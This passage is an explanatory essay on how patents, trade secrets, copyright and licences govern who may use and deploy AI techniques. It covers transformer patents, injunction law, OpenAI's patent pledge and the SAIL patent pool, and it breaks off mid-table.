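# Exclusive licensing of AI techniques and control over who may deploy them

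## What it means to hold exclusive rights over an AI technique

An AI technique is a way of building or running an AI system, such as a procedure for training a model or a design for its neural network. The inventor of a technique can publish it for everyone to use or try to keep control of it through a patent, secrecy or contracts. An inventor who keeps control can still license the technique, which means permitting others to use it on stated terms. An exclusive licence goes to one company alone, so every other company has to do without the technique or find another way to get the same result. Exclusive licensing therefore affects how many companies can build advanced AI, how quickly useful techniques spread, and who can deploy techniques that matter for safety.

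Suppose a university laboratory invents a training method that makes AI agents less likely to act outside the scope their users authorised. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, such as sending emails, running code and moving files. Licensing is a common way for universities to bring research results to market, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's manual *Successful Technology Licensing* (2015). This university has no AI products of its own, so the method will do little good until a company uses it, and the university must choose a licensee. The rights it can offer depend on which parts of the invention the law lets it own.

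### Which right covers which part

In US law, no single right covers an entire AI system. Lawyers at Sidley Austin, writing in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), break the system into components and consider which right fits each one. Their analysis applies only to US law. Patents in particular are national, so the owner of a patent in one country cannot use it to sue over infringement in another (Calvin and Leung, *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, 2020).

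Copyright applies most clearly to software. Code that a person writes counts as a literary work and is protected for the author's life plus 70 years, or for 95 or 120 years if it is a work made for hire. But copyright covers the text of a program, not what the program does. If the laboratory publishes a paper on its method, a rival can write new code from the paper and owe the university nothing under copyright.

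Copyright does not cover a training method. It also does not cover a network's architecture, or overall design, which counts as an idea. A patent can cover a method, or a system that embodies an architecture, if it claims more than an abstract idea (a test that patents on generic machine learning often fail in court). Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the owner may exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, normally until 20 years after the application. For a process, the right extends to the products made by it. A patent on a training method could therefore cover the trained model, if a file of numbers counts as a "product". The wording of the statute leaves that open.

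The patent only gives the university the power to exclude others from using its method, not a right to use the method itself. If the method builds on a step that another company has patented, the university's licensee needs that company's permission too. WIPO treats this as ordinary in its manual on negotiating licences. Companies that can block each other may exchange permissions in a cross-licence.

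Weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, are among the most valuable things a developer has, but they fit the traditional rights badly. According to Chambers, bare numerical values fall outside patent law. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that copyright probably fails as well, because it requires a human author and no human chooses the individual numbers. Compiled software is a decent counterexample, since it is also a string of digits that people cannot read, and copying it is still infringement. They reply that a compiler translates a program somebody wrote by hand, whereas training has no handwritten original to translate. Their reply seems right, but it is not a court ruling. According to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights as of mid-2026.

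Developers mostly rely on secrecy instead. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The protection needs no registration and has no end date, but it is easily lost. For example, an employee can put it at risk by pasting confidential material into another company's chatbot.

| Right | What it can cover in an AI system | How long it lasts | Is independent invention a defence? |
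|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Training methods; systems that embody an architecture | 20 years from filing | No |
| Copyright | Code and documentation that people write | Life plus 70 years; 95 or 120 years for works made for hire | Yes |
| Trade secret | Weights, training data, unpublished methods | As long as the secret holds | Yes |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | As long as the parties agree | Outsiders need no defence, because a contract binds only its parties |

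Whether a right covers independent development matters a great deal in a field where several laboratories pursue the same result at once. Under the U.S. Code (2021), reverse engineering and independent derivation are not "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, so a rival that works out the method alone may use it. Patent law is harsher on such rivals. Lemley (2007), in *Should Patent Infringement Require Proof of Copying?*, observes that patent owners control the use of an idea even by people who developed it without knowing of the patent, a power he finds nowhere else in intellectual property or real property law.

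Evidence from patent litigation suggests that many software defendants arrived at the technology on their own. Cotropia and Lemley (2008), in *Copying in Patent Law*, tried to measure how often patent defendants had copied anything. In a random sample of 193 complaints, only 21 alleged copying. Courts found copying in 33 of 1,871 reported decisions, or 1.76 per cent, and in computers and software the share was below 1 per cent. These figures probably understate copying, since a patent owner can win without proving it and courts seldom make a finding on it. But owners have a reason to allege it, because it helps to show wilful infringement and so to increase the damages. The figures predate modern AI, though nothing about AI research suggests that parallel discovery has become less common.

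The university would struggle to protect the same method with both a patent and secrecy. A patent has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and academics want to publish anyway. Publishing the method ends its secrecy, so the university's exclusivity over it would come almost entirely from the patent. Secrecy would still cover whatever the paper leaves out, such as the training data and the record of what failed.

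An owner may also hold a right without planning to exclude anyone. Calvin and Leung describe how, around 2020, Google, Microsoft and other large developers accumulated machine-learning patents while publishing research and releasing code. Google and DeepMind said they held their patents defensively, to deter lawsuits by threatening to countersue. The number of patents is therefore a poor measure of how many techniques are closed to others.

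### What a licence can grant

An exclusive licence allows one party to use a technique and excludes everyone else, including the owner. If a university grants one to an AI developer, its own laboratory loses the right to use the method, which is why a sample contract in WIPO's manual reserves the licensor's right to use the invention for teaching and research. A sole licence also has only one licensee, but the owner can keep using the technique, so the laboratory would not need a special clause. A non-exclusive licence lets the owner license the technique to any number of other developers. WIPO warns that people confuse the terms in practice and write "exclusive" when they mean "sole", so it is worth checking a licence's clauses as well as its title.

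Owners can also divide exclusive rights by field of use or by time. A field of use limits a licence to stated applications. WIPO gives the example of a vaccine, with one licensee for cancer and others for hepatitis and other diseases. The university could likewise license its method to one company for coding agents and to another for agents that handle medical records. For time, one of WIPO's sample clauses makes a licence exclusive for five years and non-exclusive after that.

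Another of the sample clauses covers sublicensing, the licensee's right to license the technique to others. It lets the licensee alone decide whether to grant sublicences and to whom. If the university signed that clause along with an exclusive licence, a developer would decide whether its competitors got the method, and the university would have no say. The university could instead require its written approval for each sublicence.

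WIPO reports that most owners prefer non-exclusive licences because they then do not depend on one licensee's success. Companies that must spend heavily to finish an early-stage technology usually want exclusivity, at least in some territories. Practice also differs by industry, and Heiden and Bereuter, in *Licensing based business models*, call exclusive licences typical of the life sciences and non-exclusive ones typical of information and communications technology. They also mention exclusivity by field of use as an option for platform technologies, which serve many products. The university's method does not fit neatly into any of these patterns. It is software research that could go into every agent on the market, but it may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works at scale, and the company that pays for the run will want something in return.

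An exclusive licensee can also take the rights and do nothing with them. Licensors guard against this by requiring a minimum annual royalty, and a licensee that fails to pay it can lose the licence or its exclusivity.

### The method, the running system and the know-how

Suppose the university grants one developer an exclusive patent licence. The developer then controls the right to use the method in the United States. This gives it only limited power, because control over AI also depends on access to working systems and on the people who know how to build them.

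Most customers of an AI company use its models by sending requests to its servers through an application programming interface (API), and never handle the training methods or model weights. The company can cut a customer off by closing the account, without needing a patent or a court. Henderson and Lemley recount how OpenAI banned a developer's account after a political action committee used OpenAI's model to build a "clone" of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. This control depends on the company noticing the misuse, and it ends when the company releases the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, and the company has only legal action left. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted the weights of its Llama model, but eventually gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests.

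Know-how is the practical knowledge that inventors have but their paper leaves out, such as which data to pick, which settings ruin the result, and how to tell early that a run is going wrong. WIPO warns that a licensee may obtain a patent but neglect to obtain the know-how and training that go with it. The law gives owners only limited control over know-how. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, facts an employee has merely memorised at work can count as trade secrets, but the employee's personal skills are treated separately. The U.S. Code counts the holder of a licence in a trade secret among its owners, so a licensee may be able to sue over a theft directly.

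Different parties can easily end up with these kinds of control. If the university's lead researcher takes a job with a rival developer, the rival gains much of the know-how but infringes the patent if it uses the method without permission. The licensee has permission but may struggle to make the method work. A hospital that rents the licensee's agent benefits from both the know-how and the permission but controls neither, and it loses the agent as soon as the licensee closes its account.

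### Why the purpose of the technique matters

Exclusivity can help or harm safety, depending on what happens when others cannot use the technique. Some techniques lower risk when companies deploy them, so the harm comes from companies not adopting them. Henderson and Lemley mention research on safeguards for openly released models that would make harmful modification harder and more costly. An exclusive licence to one developer would leave other developers' open models without that protection. Exclusivity is easiest to justify here if no company would otherwise pay to finish the work, because one protected model is better than none.

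A technique is hazardous if deploying it raises risk. For example, people regularly modify openly available image generators to make nonconsensual intimate images of real people, and a more efficient procedure for doing so would be hazardous. Exclusive rights are useful here because an owner who licenses nobody can reduce use of the procedure, at least among people with something to lose in a lawsuit. However, applying for a patent makes the procedure public, and keeping it secret works only until somebody else discovers it.

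The university's method is an enabling technique, meaning that it improves safety and also makes a more capable system fit to sell. A company that does not trust its agents will hesitate to give them access to customers' bank accounts, but it may go ahead if the method makes them more reliable. There are then more deployments, though each is less likely to cause harm. Expected harm is roughly the number of deployments multiplied by the chance of harm in each one and by the average size of the harm. If the average size stays the same, expected harm rises whenever the number of deployments grows by a larger factor than the chance of harm shrinks. It can also rise because companies give their agents more dangerous jobs.

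Exclusivity confines the extra deployments to one company, but it also keeps the method from competitors that may deploy agents without it. The net effect therefore depends heavily on how carefully the licensee tests its agents, how much access it gives them, and whether it pulls them back after an accident.

Suppose the highest bid for the university's method comes from a large developer that has weak safety commitments and wants an exclusive licence, while several more careful developers would each pay a smaller fee for a non-exclusive one. If the university accepts the high bid, the least careful bidder gets the better-behaved agents and a reason to sell many more of them. If it refuses to license the method to that company at all, the company will probably keep selling its existing agents without the method.

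## When a patent can stop others from using an AI technique

If the university refuses to license its method to the developer with weak safety commitments, the refusal only matters if the patent can stop that developer from using the method anyway. That depends on five conditions. First, the patent office has to grant the patent, and courts have to uphold it if the developer challenges it. Second, the claims, the numbered sentences that define the invention, have to cover what the developer does and any easy substitute. Third, the university has to find out that the developer is using the method. Fourth, it has to persuade a court to order the developer to stop, not merely to pay. Fifth, all of this has to happen in a country where the university holds a patent. A patent that looks fairly strong on every condition can still be weak overall. For example, if each condition had an independent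 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time.

### Whether the method is patentable

The bar on patenting abstract ideas is a problem for machine learning, because US courts treat mathematics as an abstract idea and training a network involves a lot of arithmetic. Courts use a two-step test from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court struck down patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades. A court first asks whether the claims amount to an excluded concept, such as an abstract idea. If so, it asks whether the claims add an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application. Running the idea on an ordinary computer does not count. *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025), a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, discusses the test and its first major application to machine learning.

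In *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, invalidated patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to draw up maps of which programmes a broadcaster shows where. According to Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the court accepted that machine learning may lead to patentable improvements but held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit* explains that training the models iteratively and adjusting them to new data did not make the patents valid, because the court considered this inherent in machine learning. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Federal Circuit Delivers Blow to AI-Based Patents in Precedential Decision* notes that the court relied heavily on Recentive's own concessions. Another patent owner might not make them, so the ruling may be narrower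 than it looks.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) was more generous five months later in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The case concerned a DeepMind application on "catastrophic forgetting". Baker Botts' *USPTO Appeals Review Panel Vacates PTAB Section 101 Rejection* describes this as a problem of training one model on several tasks in turn. Training on a new task changes weights that an old task depended on, so the model gets worse at the old task. DeepMind's method estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. The office's appeal board had rejected the claims as mathematics. A review panel that included the office's director overturned the rejection. USPTO's *Appeals Review Panel vacates PTAB new ground of rejection* lists the improvements that persuaded the panel, including lower storage needs and a simpler system.

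USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) made the *Desjardins* ruling binding on the appeal board that November, and a USPTO memo added it to the examiners' manual. The ruling did not give DeepMind a patent, because the panel left a rejection for obviousness in place, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points out. An invention must also be new, not obvious to a skilled person, and adequately described. The panel said that examiners should focus on these requirements, in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins* (2025).

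Courts do not have to follow the patent office's view of the law. If the university sued, the developer could ask a judge to apply *Recentive* to a patent that an examiner had granted under *Desjardins*. The outcome would probably depend on what the university claimed. A claim to ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) applied to records of unauthorised actions looks a lot like Recentive's patents, while a claim to a new way of calculating the reward, with evidence that it changes how the model learns, looks more like DeepMind's.

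The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs only "as such", and the European Patent Office treats a claim that includes any hardware as outside the exclusion. Inventive step, Europe's counterpart to non-obviousness, is a harder test because examiners count only features that contribute to the invention's technical character. The office's guidelines treat a neural network that detects irregular heartbeats as technical, but not one that merely sorts documents by their text.

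UK courts used their own test until the Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The applicant had trained a neural network to match measurable properties of media files, such as a song's tempo, with people's emotional responses. JUVE Patent's *Emotional Perception and 8 New Square reopen AI case at Supreme Court* reports that the judges classed a neural network as a computer program, but held that the exclusion did not apply because the system needed hardware, even if only ordinary hardware. An "intermediate step" then removes features that do not contribute to the technical character, according to Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026). The ruling makes the exclusion easier to overcome, but an application can still fail for lack of an inventive step. The university could argue that keeping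 an agent within its permissions is technical because it controls what a computer does, but an examiner might see it as enforcing an office rule.

If the university wants a European patent, it also has to file before it publishes, because an inventor's own paper normally counts against the application there. US law gives inventors a year after publication to file. Google filed before publishing the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. One of the resulting patents, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), traces back to an application filed on 23 May 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) made the design public 20 days later.

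### Whether the claims cover what others build

A company infringes a patent claim only if its system or method includes every element of that claim, although US courts read claims slightly more broadly to cover trivial substitutions. A rival can therefore avoid infringement by dropping an element or making a non-trivial change to one, as long as the result still works.

The transformer is a good test case because so many companies use it. In the original design, an encoder turns the input into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses them to produce the output piece by piece. Cravath's *How ChatGPT Understands Context* (2024) explains that OpenAI's GPT models are called "decoder-only" because they have no encoder. Many people think Google's first transformer patent, US 10,452,978, requires both an encoder and a decoder and so does not cover GPT models.

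But in September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced its decoder-only GPT-2, Google filed a continuation of that patent. A continuation is a further application that keeps the original description and date but makes new claims. Owners can write those claims with competitors' products in mind, whether or not Google did so. The USPTO granted the continuation in 2020 as US 10,719,764, and its main claim does not mention an encoder.

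| What the main claim of the 2020 patent requires | Whether a decoder-only chatbot has it |
|---|---|
| Computers running a network that turns an input sequence into an output sequence | Yes: a prompt goes in and a reply comes out |
| A decoder whose input includes a representation of each item in the input sequence | Yes, if the numbers that stand for the words of the prompt count as a "representation"; no, if an encoder must produce them |
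| One or more subnetworks that take in data for earlier output positions at each step | Arguable, because many systems store earlier results |
| Self-attention that uses queries, keys and values | Yes |

Every GPT-style model uses self-attention to relate each token (a word or fragment of a word) to the others. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens to calculate how relevant each one is, then adds up their values, giving more weight to the relevant ones.

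The dispute would be about whether the "representation" in the main claim requires an encoder. Google's reading, that it doesn't, fits the wording better. A later claim in the same patent adds a layer that connects the decoder to encoder outputs, and courts usually presume that the main claim doesn't require a feature added in a later one, which favours Google. However, the patent's description presents the invention as an encoder and a decoder working together. A defendant could argue that the main claim implicitly requires an encoder, or that if it doesn't, it covers more than Google described and is therefore invalid.

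The element about earlier output positions gives defendants another argument. Read literally, it requires the network to calculate a query for each earlier position at every step. Commercial systems commonly store the old keys and values and calculate a query only for the newest token. Google could reply that the difference is trivial. If a court disagreed, these systems would avoid infringing the claim, even though engineers adopted the method for speed.

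Google also applied for patents on the decoder-only design. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) claims a method that, for each new token, joins the prompt to the tokens generated so far, passes the combined sequence through layers of masked self-attention to score each possible next token, and selects one. This is close to a description of how a chatbot writes, but it is the claim as filed, and applicants often have to narrow their claims to get a patent. Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a listing of one inventor's patents, shows grants under this title in January 2023 and January 2024, and Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot* shows another in July 2025. Google can enforce only the claims in those granted patents.

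Both groups of patents could last until 2038, 20 years after Google's first full applications, so leaving out the encoder may not be enough to avoid infringement. To be safe, a company would have to give up self-attention, perhaps for a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. This would be expensive for a company that has built its software and hardware around transformers. So far Google's rivals have used transformers freely, which fits Google's defensive approach to patents.

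Training methods are often easier to replace. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer asks people which of two answers they prefer, trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, and trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, published in 2023, trains the language model directly on those choices, without a separate reward model. A patent whose claims required a separate reward model would not have covered it.

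The university could try to block such substitutes by claiming the result, for example any training that keeps an agent within its authorised scope. In *Claiming the Attention Layer*, Baek warns that claims on what a transformer does, rather than how it does it, are often open to design-arounds and validity challenges, and may cover things earlier architectures already did. Baek suggests also claiming the specific operations of the attention layer. An older paper with the same aim could invalidate the university's broad claim. A claim on one exact calculation would be safer from such papers but would leave rivals more room to design around it.

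### Whether the owner can detect the use

Suppose the developer's agents stop exceeding their permissions. The developer may have copied the university's method, cleaned up its training data, or added a separate program that blocks unauthorised actions. An outsider who can only send requests through an API will struggle to tell which, because different training methods can produce models that behave alike.

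The use of a patented architecture is easier to detect than the use of a patented training method. A company that releases a model's weights usually also publishes the code to run them, and anyone can compare that code with a patent's claims. The weights don't record how the company trained them, so a claim on training is harder to enforce than a claim on generating text. Training may also happen only once, inside a company's data centre, while text generation happens whenever a customer sends a prompt. The best evidence of a training method usually comes from research papers, technical reports and former employees, and a developer that expects a lawsuit can leave the method out of its papers.

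A US lawsuit can reveal much of this. During discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, the university could demand the training code and logs and question engineers under oath. But first it needs enough facts for a plausible complaint, and a judge can dismiss one that rests on a guess. Discovery therefore helps only an owner that already has good reason to suspect a particular company.

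Even with discovery, the logs may be incomplete. Judges also often let only outside lawyers and experts see a defendant's source code, so the university's researchers, who know the method best, might never see it. Courts in most of continental Europe order much less disclosure.

Under another US rule, a court can presume that a product was made by a patented process if it probably was and the patent owner made a reasonable effort to determine the process used but could not. The accused company then has to prove that the product was made another way. The rule applies only to products, so its use here again depends on whether a file of weights is a product.

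### Whether a court will order the user to stop

Until 2006, US courts issued an injunction, an order to stop, almost automatically after finding that a company had infringed a valid patent. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *eBay v. MercExchange*. MercExchange owned a patent on a kind of online marketplace, and a jury had found that eBay infringed it. The Court held that a patent owner seeking an injunction must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

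An owner that sells no product will find it hard to show that the harm is irreparable or that money is inadequate. It has no customers to lose, and any licences it has already granted show that it will accept money, and roughly how much. The court may then let the infringer keep using the technique in return for a royalty. The careless developer that the university refused would get something close to a non-exclusive licence, at a price set by a judge.

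A university that only licenses its patents can still get an injunction. In *eBay* the Supreme Court refused to rule out injunctions for all such owners, and it said university researchers might reasonably prefer licensing to making products. The next year a federal court in Texas granted an injunction to CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, over a patent on wireless networking, even though CSIRO sold no such equipment. An appeals court later sent the case back to reconsider whether the patent was valid.

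Patent owners are more likely to win an injunction when they compete with the infringer, and an exclusive licence can give a university some of that advantage. If the university and its exclusive licensee sue together, the licensee can point to customers it is losing. A university with ten non-exclusive licensees has a weaker argument, because the harm from an eleventh user looks like something the same fee would compensate. A university that wants to keep the technique from a particular company may therefore weaken its case for an injunction by licensing it widely.

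The public interest can also count against the owner. In *Bard v. Gore* (2009), a federal court in Arizona refused to order infringing vascular grafts off the market because patients needed them, and ordered a royalty instead. A developer could make a similar argument about a training method that makes its agents safer. The public interest could also help an owner that wants to restrain a hazardous technique, which is the idea behind some proposals to slow AI with patents. But such an owner would probably not sell anything, so it would still have to explain why money is not enough. No owner can get an injunction against the US government's own use of a patented technique; it can only claim compensation.

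German courts favor patent owners more. They normally order an infringer to stop, although since 2021 German patent law has allowed an exception where an order would be disproportionate.

### Research use and national borders

In the United States, the exemption from patents for academic research is very narrow. John Madey, a physicist who had run a laser laboratory at Duke University, sued Duke for continuing to use equipment covered by his patents after he left. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the exemption to use for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry. Research that furthers an institution's business does not qualify, even at a non-profit, and the court counted teaching students and attracting grants as a university's business.

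A US safety institute that rebuilt the university's training method to check whether it works would therefore need permission, at least in principle. Owners have little to gain from suing over a small experiment, but an institute's lawyers may not want to rely on that, especially since the exclusive licensee might dislike the results. Germany and the UK exempt experiments that study the invention itself, so the same test would be safer there. The exemption may not cover using the method as a tool in another project.

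The university also has to file and pay for patents in each place where it wants them. Google has sought patents on the transformer outside the United States, with a Canadian patent listed under Shazeer and a European application in the European Patent Office's *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (2023). A university with a smaller budget will probably file in fewer places, and a developer can train its models somewhere the university has no patent.

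The law on cross-border use depends heavily on what the patent claims. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), a case about BlackBerry email, part of the accused system was in Canada. The Federal Circuit held that using a method infringes a US method claim only if every step takes place in the United States. Using the whole system could still infringe a system claim, because customers in the United States controlled the system and benefited from it there. If the careless developer trained its agents abroad, the training would not infringe the university's US method claim.

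The university could try to stop the trained model from entering the country, since US law also covers imported products made by a patented process. But the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this rule covers manufactured physical goods, not information. Weights look more like information, although a district court in California later accepted an electronic catalogue as a product. If the weights stay on a foreign server while Americans use the agent through an API, the developer may not be importing anything. A claim on the running agent would give the university a better chance, but only if the university can describe a feature of the agent that the training method produced.

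## Whether AI patents concentrate control

If the university can enforce its patent, it can stop one developer from using one method. The broader worry about AI patents is that a few companies own most of them, that the patents cover methods every developer needs, and that the owners will use them to shut out competitors. Patents would then affect who can build advanced AI. The case for this worry is weaker than it looks, partly because some of the largest owners of AI patents don't build the leading models.

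### Who owns the patents

China accounted for 74 per cent of the AI patents filed between 2010 and 2024, according to a 2025 Stanford report cited in Scherer (2026), *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*. But a Chinese patent has no force in the United States, and many Chinese patents are weak. Calvin and Leung explain that the government paid researchers to file whether or not the invention had merit, and that most Chinese technology filings were for "utility models", which are examined less strictly and last only 10 years. Chinese owners let 61 per cent of utility models and 37 per cent of full invention patents lapse early, compared with 15 per cent for US patents. These figures cover all technologies and date from around 2018.

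The figures for individual companies are less complete. Calvin and Leung report that Microsoft held the most US machine-learning patents from 2000 to 2015, before the transformer was introduced. Scherer has newer data, but only on the nine members of the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, a group of companies that agreed in April 2026 to license certain AI patents to one another. Of the members' patents that would probably qualify for sharing, IBM owned 60.2 per cent, Microsoft 31.7 per cent and Anthropic 0.3 per cent. These shares exclude Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon, which also have large patent collections, so they don't show how concentrated ownership is across the industry.

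A company can build leading models with hardly any patents. PatentVest, a firm that sells patent analysis, estimates that Anthropic holds about 17 patent families (a family is the group of patents that stem from one invention). Anthropic bought nearly all of them and filed only about one itself. IBM has far more patents but is not among the leaders in frontier models, so patents don't seem to decide who can build advanced AI.

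### Whether other developers need the patented methods

A patent on a product feature gives its owner less power than a patent on a training method, because rivals can more easily do without the feature. PatentVest claims that OpenAI and Anthropic both patent their products and leave the underlying science unpatented. Anthropic's one patent on its own invention, for example, covers an agent that operates a computer. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) similarly found that OpenAI's applications covered the main uses of ChatGPT and described the models' architecture and training only in broad terms.

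Patent offices keep most applications secret for about 18 months, so newer filings on training methods could exist without anyone outside the companies knowing. Google's old transformer patents are the clearest exception to the pattern. They arguably cover a design that nearly every language model uses, so Google is better placed than IBM to exclude rivals if it ever chose to.

### Why large owners hold back

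Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer, Suzanne Michel, who in 2013 compared the industry's patent portfolios to "mutually assured destruction". Suppose a developer could win $100 million by suing a rival over its training software. If the rival owns patents that the developer's own products infringe, a countersuit might cost the developer $150 million, so it is better off not suing. Large technology companies are especially exposed to countersuits because they sell so many products. A company that sued Google over machine learning might face countersuits over search, phones or online advertising.

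This explains how companies can collect software patents while disliking them. In 2014 Google, Amazon and Facebook told the US Supreme Court that abstract software patents had impaired innovation, but kept filing for patents. Deterrence can also fail between companies that both make products. Google bought Motorola for about $12 billion in 2011, at the height of the smartphone patent suits, and market analysts thought it mainly wanted Motorola's patents. Calvin and Leung suggest that Apple might not have fought Google if Google had owned those patents sooner.

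Deterrence doesn't work against a patent-assertion entity, a company that makes money by licensing patents and suing over them. It makes no products, so nobody can countersue it for infringement. A small company with few sales has much the same advantage. Singular Computing had little business for Google to countersue over when it sued Google in 2019 over the chips that Google uses for AI. Google settled in January 2024, during the trial. The university in the example also sells nothing, so a developer's patent portfolio wouldn't deter it from suing either.

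Start-ups sell products that a large company can sue over, but they have few patents to threaten it with in return. A patent portfolio large enough to deter lawsuits is also expensive to maintain. Calvin and Leung estimate that upkeep fees alone could cost Google, which has more than 50,000 active patents, tens of millions of dollars. Defensive patenting can therefore favour large companies even if they never sue, because a start-up's investors may worry that they will. This is probably the most plausible way for AI patents to concentrate control.

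It is hard to measure how often any of this happens. As of 2020, Calvin and Leung had found no large-scale patent litigation over broad machine-learning concepts. The suits they did find, by Waymo against Uber and by Baidu against JingChi, concerned trade secrets in self-driving cars. Since then, companies have complained mostly about patent assertion entities. SAIL warned in its launch statement that some AI patents will inevitably end up with such entities, and Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained* links SAIL's founding to a rise in AI patent suits and demands but gives no count. Court records would understate the problem because many companies pay for a licence after a threatening letter instead of going to court.

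### Three predictions from 2020

Calvin and Leung described three ways that AI companies' use of patents could develop. In one, deterrence holds and companies keep publishing their research, partly because good researchers want to work where they can publish.

In another scenario, a large company starts suing rivals over its AI patents. Calvin and Leung's example is IBM, which had many AI patents and a struggling core business. Rivals countersue, patent assertion entities file their own suits, and developers become secretive. Releasing a model could give a competitor evidence of infringement, and publishing an intermediate result could help a competitor reach the next step and patent it first. Calvin and Leung take the second risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

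In the last scenario, the threat of lawsuits pushes developers into patent pools. A pool can let manufacturers license several companies' patents in one place, as the DVD6C group did for DVDs, or it can just protect its members from one another's lawsuits.

Developers did become more secretive, but for reasons other than patents. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, and OpenAI cited competition and safety. Other companies kept releasing model weights, so open research survived in part. A patent pool, SAIL, came later. According to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, there had been no official collective licensing programme for AI patents before it.

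### OpenAI's promise

In 2015 OpenAI's founders wrote that the company's patents, if any, would be "shared with the world" (quoted in LexisNexis' *Content Generating AI*, 2024). By August 2024 OpenAI had been filing patent applications for about two years. That October it made a narrower promise, which OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) repeats. OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not threaten or assert a claim against it, start a proceeding, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

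Lawyers were skeptical of OpenAI's patent pledge. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) argues that the exceptions are so broad that OpenAI has promised less than it seems. Crouch (2024) compares the pledge to Elon Musk's 2014 announcement about Tesla's patents and suspects that OpenAI's pledge may be closer to public relations than to a meaningful commitment.

The pledge's wording supports them. The exception for asserting "a claim" isn't limited to patent claims, so a newspaper that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement could lose the pledge's protection. The pledge also doesn't define "harm", so OpenAI could argue that a rival harms it by taking its customers. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* adds that the pledge may have no legal force and that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights,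 trade secrets and contracts. A company that had relied on the pledge would have some defence, since US courts sometimes stop a patent owner from suing someone it misled into thinking it wouldn't sue. But the company would first have to show that none of the exceptions applied.

The pledge's vague exception for harm could occasionally help safety. If another company's agents injured OpenAI's users, OpenAI could enforce a patent against that company without breaking the pledge. But it could also enforce one against a careful competitor, and the pledge gives outsiders no way to distinguish the two cases.

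### How the Shared AI License Foundation works

SAIL's members sign a contract instead of making promises on their websites. Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft founded it and sit on its board. eBay and TD Bank joined at the start as board observers, and Block and Figma as ordinary members. Canon and Fujitsu joined later, bringing the total to 11 companies, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026). Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP* puts the fee at $25,000 a year for every kind of member, though early-stage companies may get a discount.

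Each member gives the others a worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free licence. Members don't choose which patents to contribute. According to Legal 500, the agreement covers every patent that a member owns or has the right to license and that another member would otherwise infringe by making, using or selling foundation models or certain supporting software. The agreement defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks without completely retraining it. It doesn't define "broad" or "at scale", so lawyers will probably argue about whether the definition covers smaller and more specialised models.

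The supporting software includes tools for training, testing and monitoring models and for connecting them to other programs. The licence excludes hardware, end-user applications, user interfaces and model versions built for one domain. Genentech could therefore use IBM's patented training method to build a general model, but IBM would get no right to use a patented Genentech system for designing drugs. Members also keep their weights, data and trade secrets to themselves.

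SAIL shares far fewer patents than it advertises. In its launch statement it cited 33,000 patent families, and the figure rose to more than 62,000 when Canon joined. Scherer describes the 33,000 as patents on foundational AI, but the Shared AI License Foundation describes them only as families that its members had acquired or filed since 2019. In Scherer's data, only about 4.3 per cent of IBM's portfolio and 3 per cent of Microsoft's would qualify. The figures for Anthropic allow a rough estimate of the total. About 41 per cent of its portfolio qualifies, which is seven families if it has 17, and these make up 0.3 per cent of all qualifying patents. That implies around 2,300 qualifying families across the launch members. PatentVest and Scherer's source may count families differently, so the estimate could be well off, but the true number is probably far below 33,000.

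A member can leave SAIL but cannot take its patents back. The licences it has granted are permanent, and they bind anyone who later buys the patents. The licence it receives is less secure, as Mondaq sets out:

| What happens to the member | What happens to the licence it receives |
|---|---|
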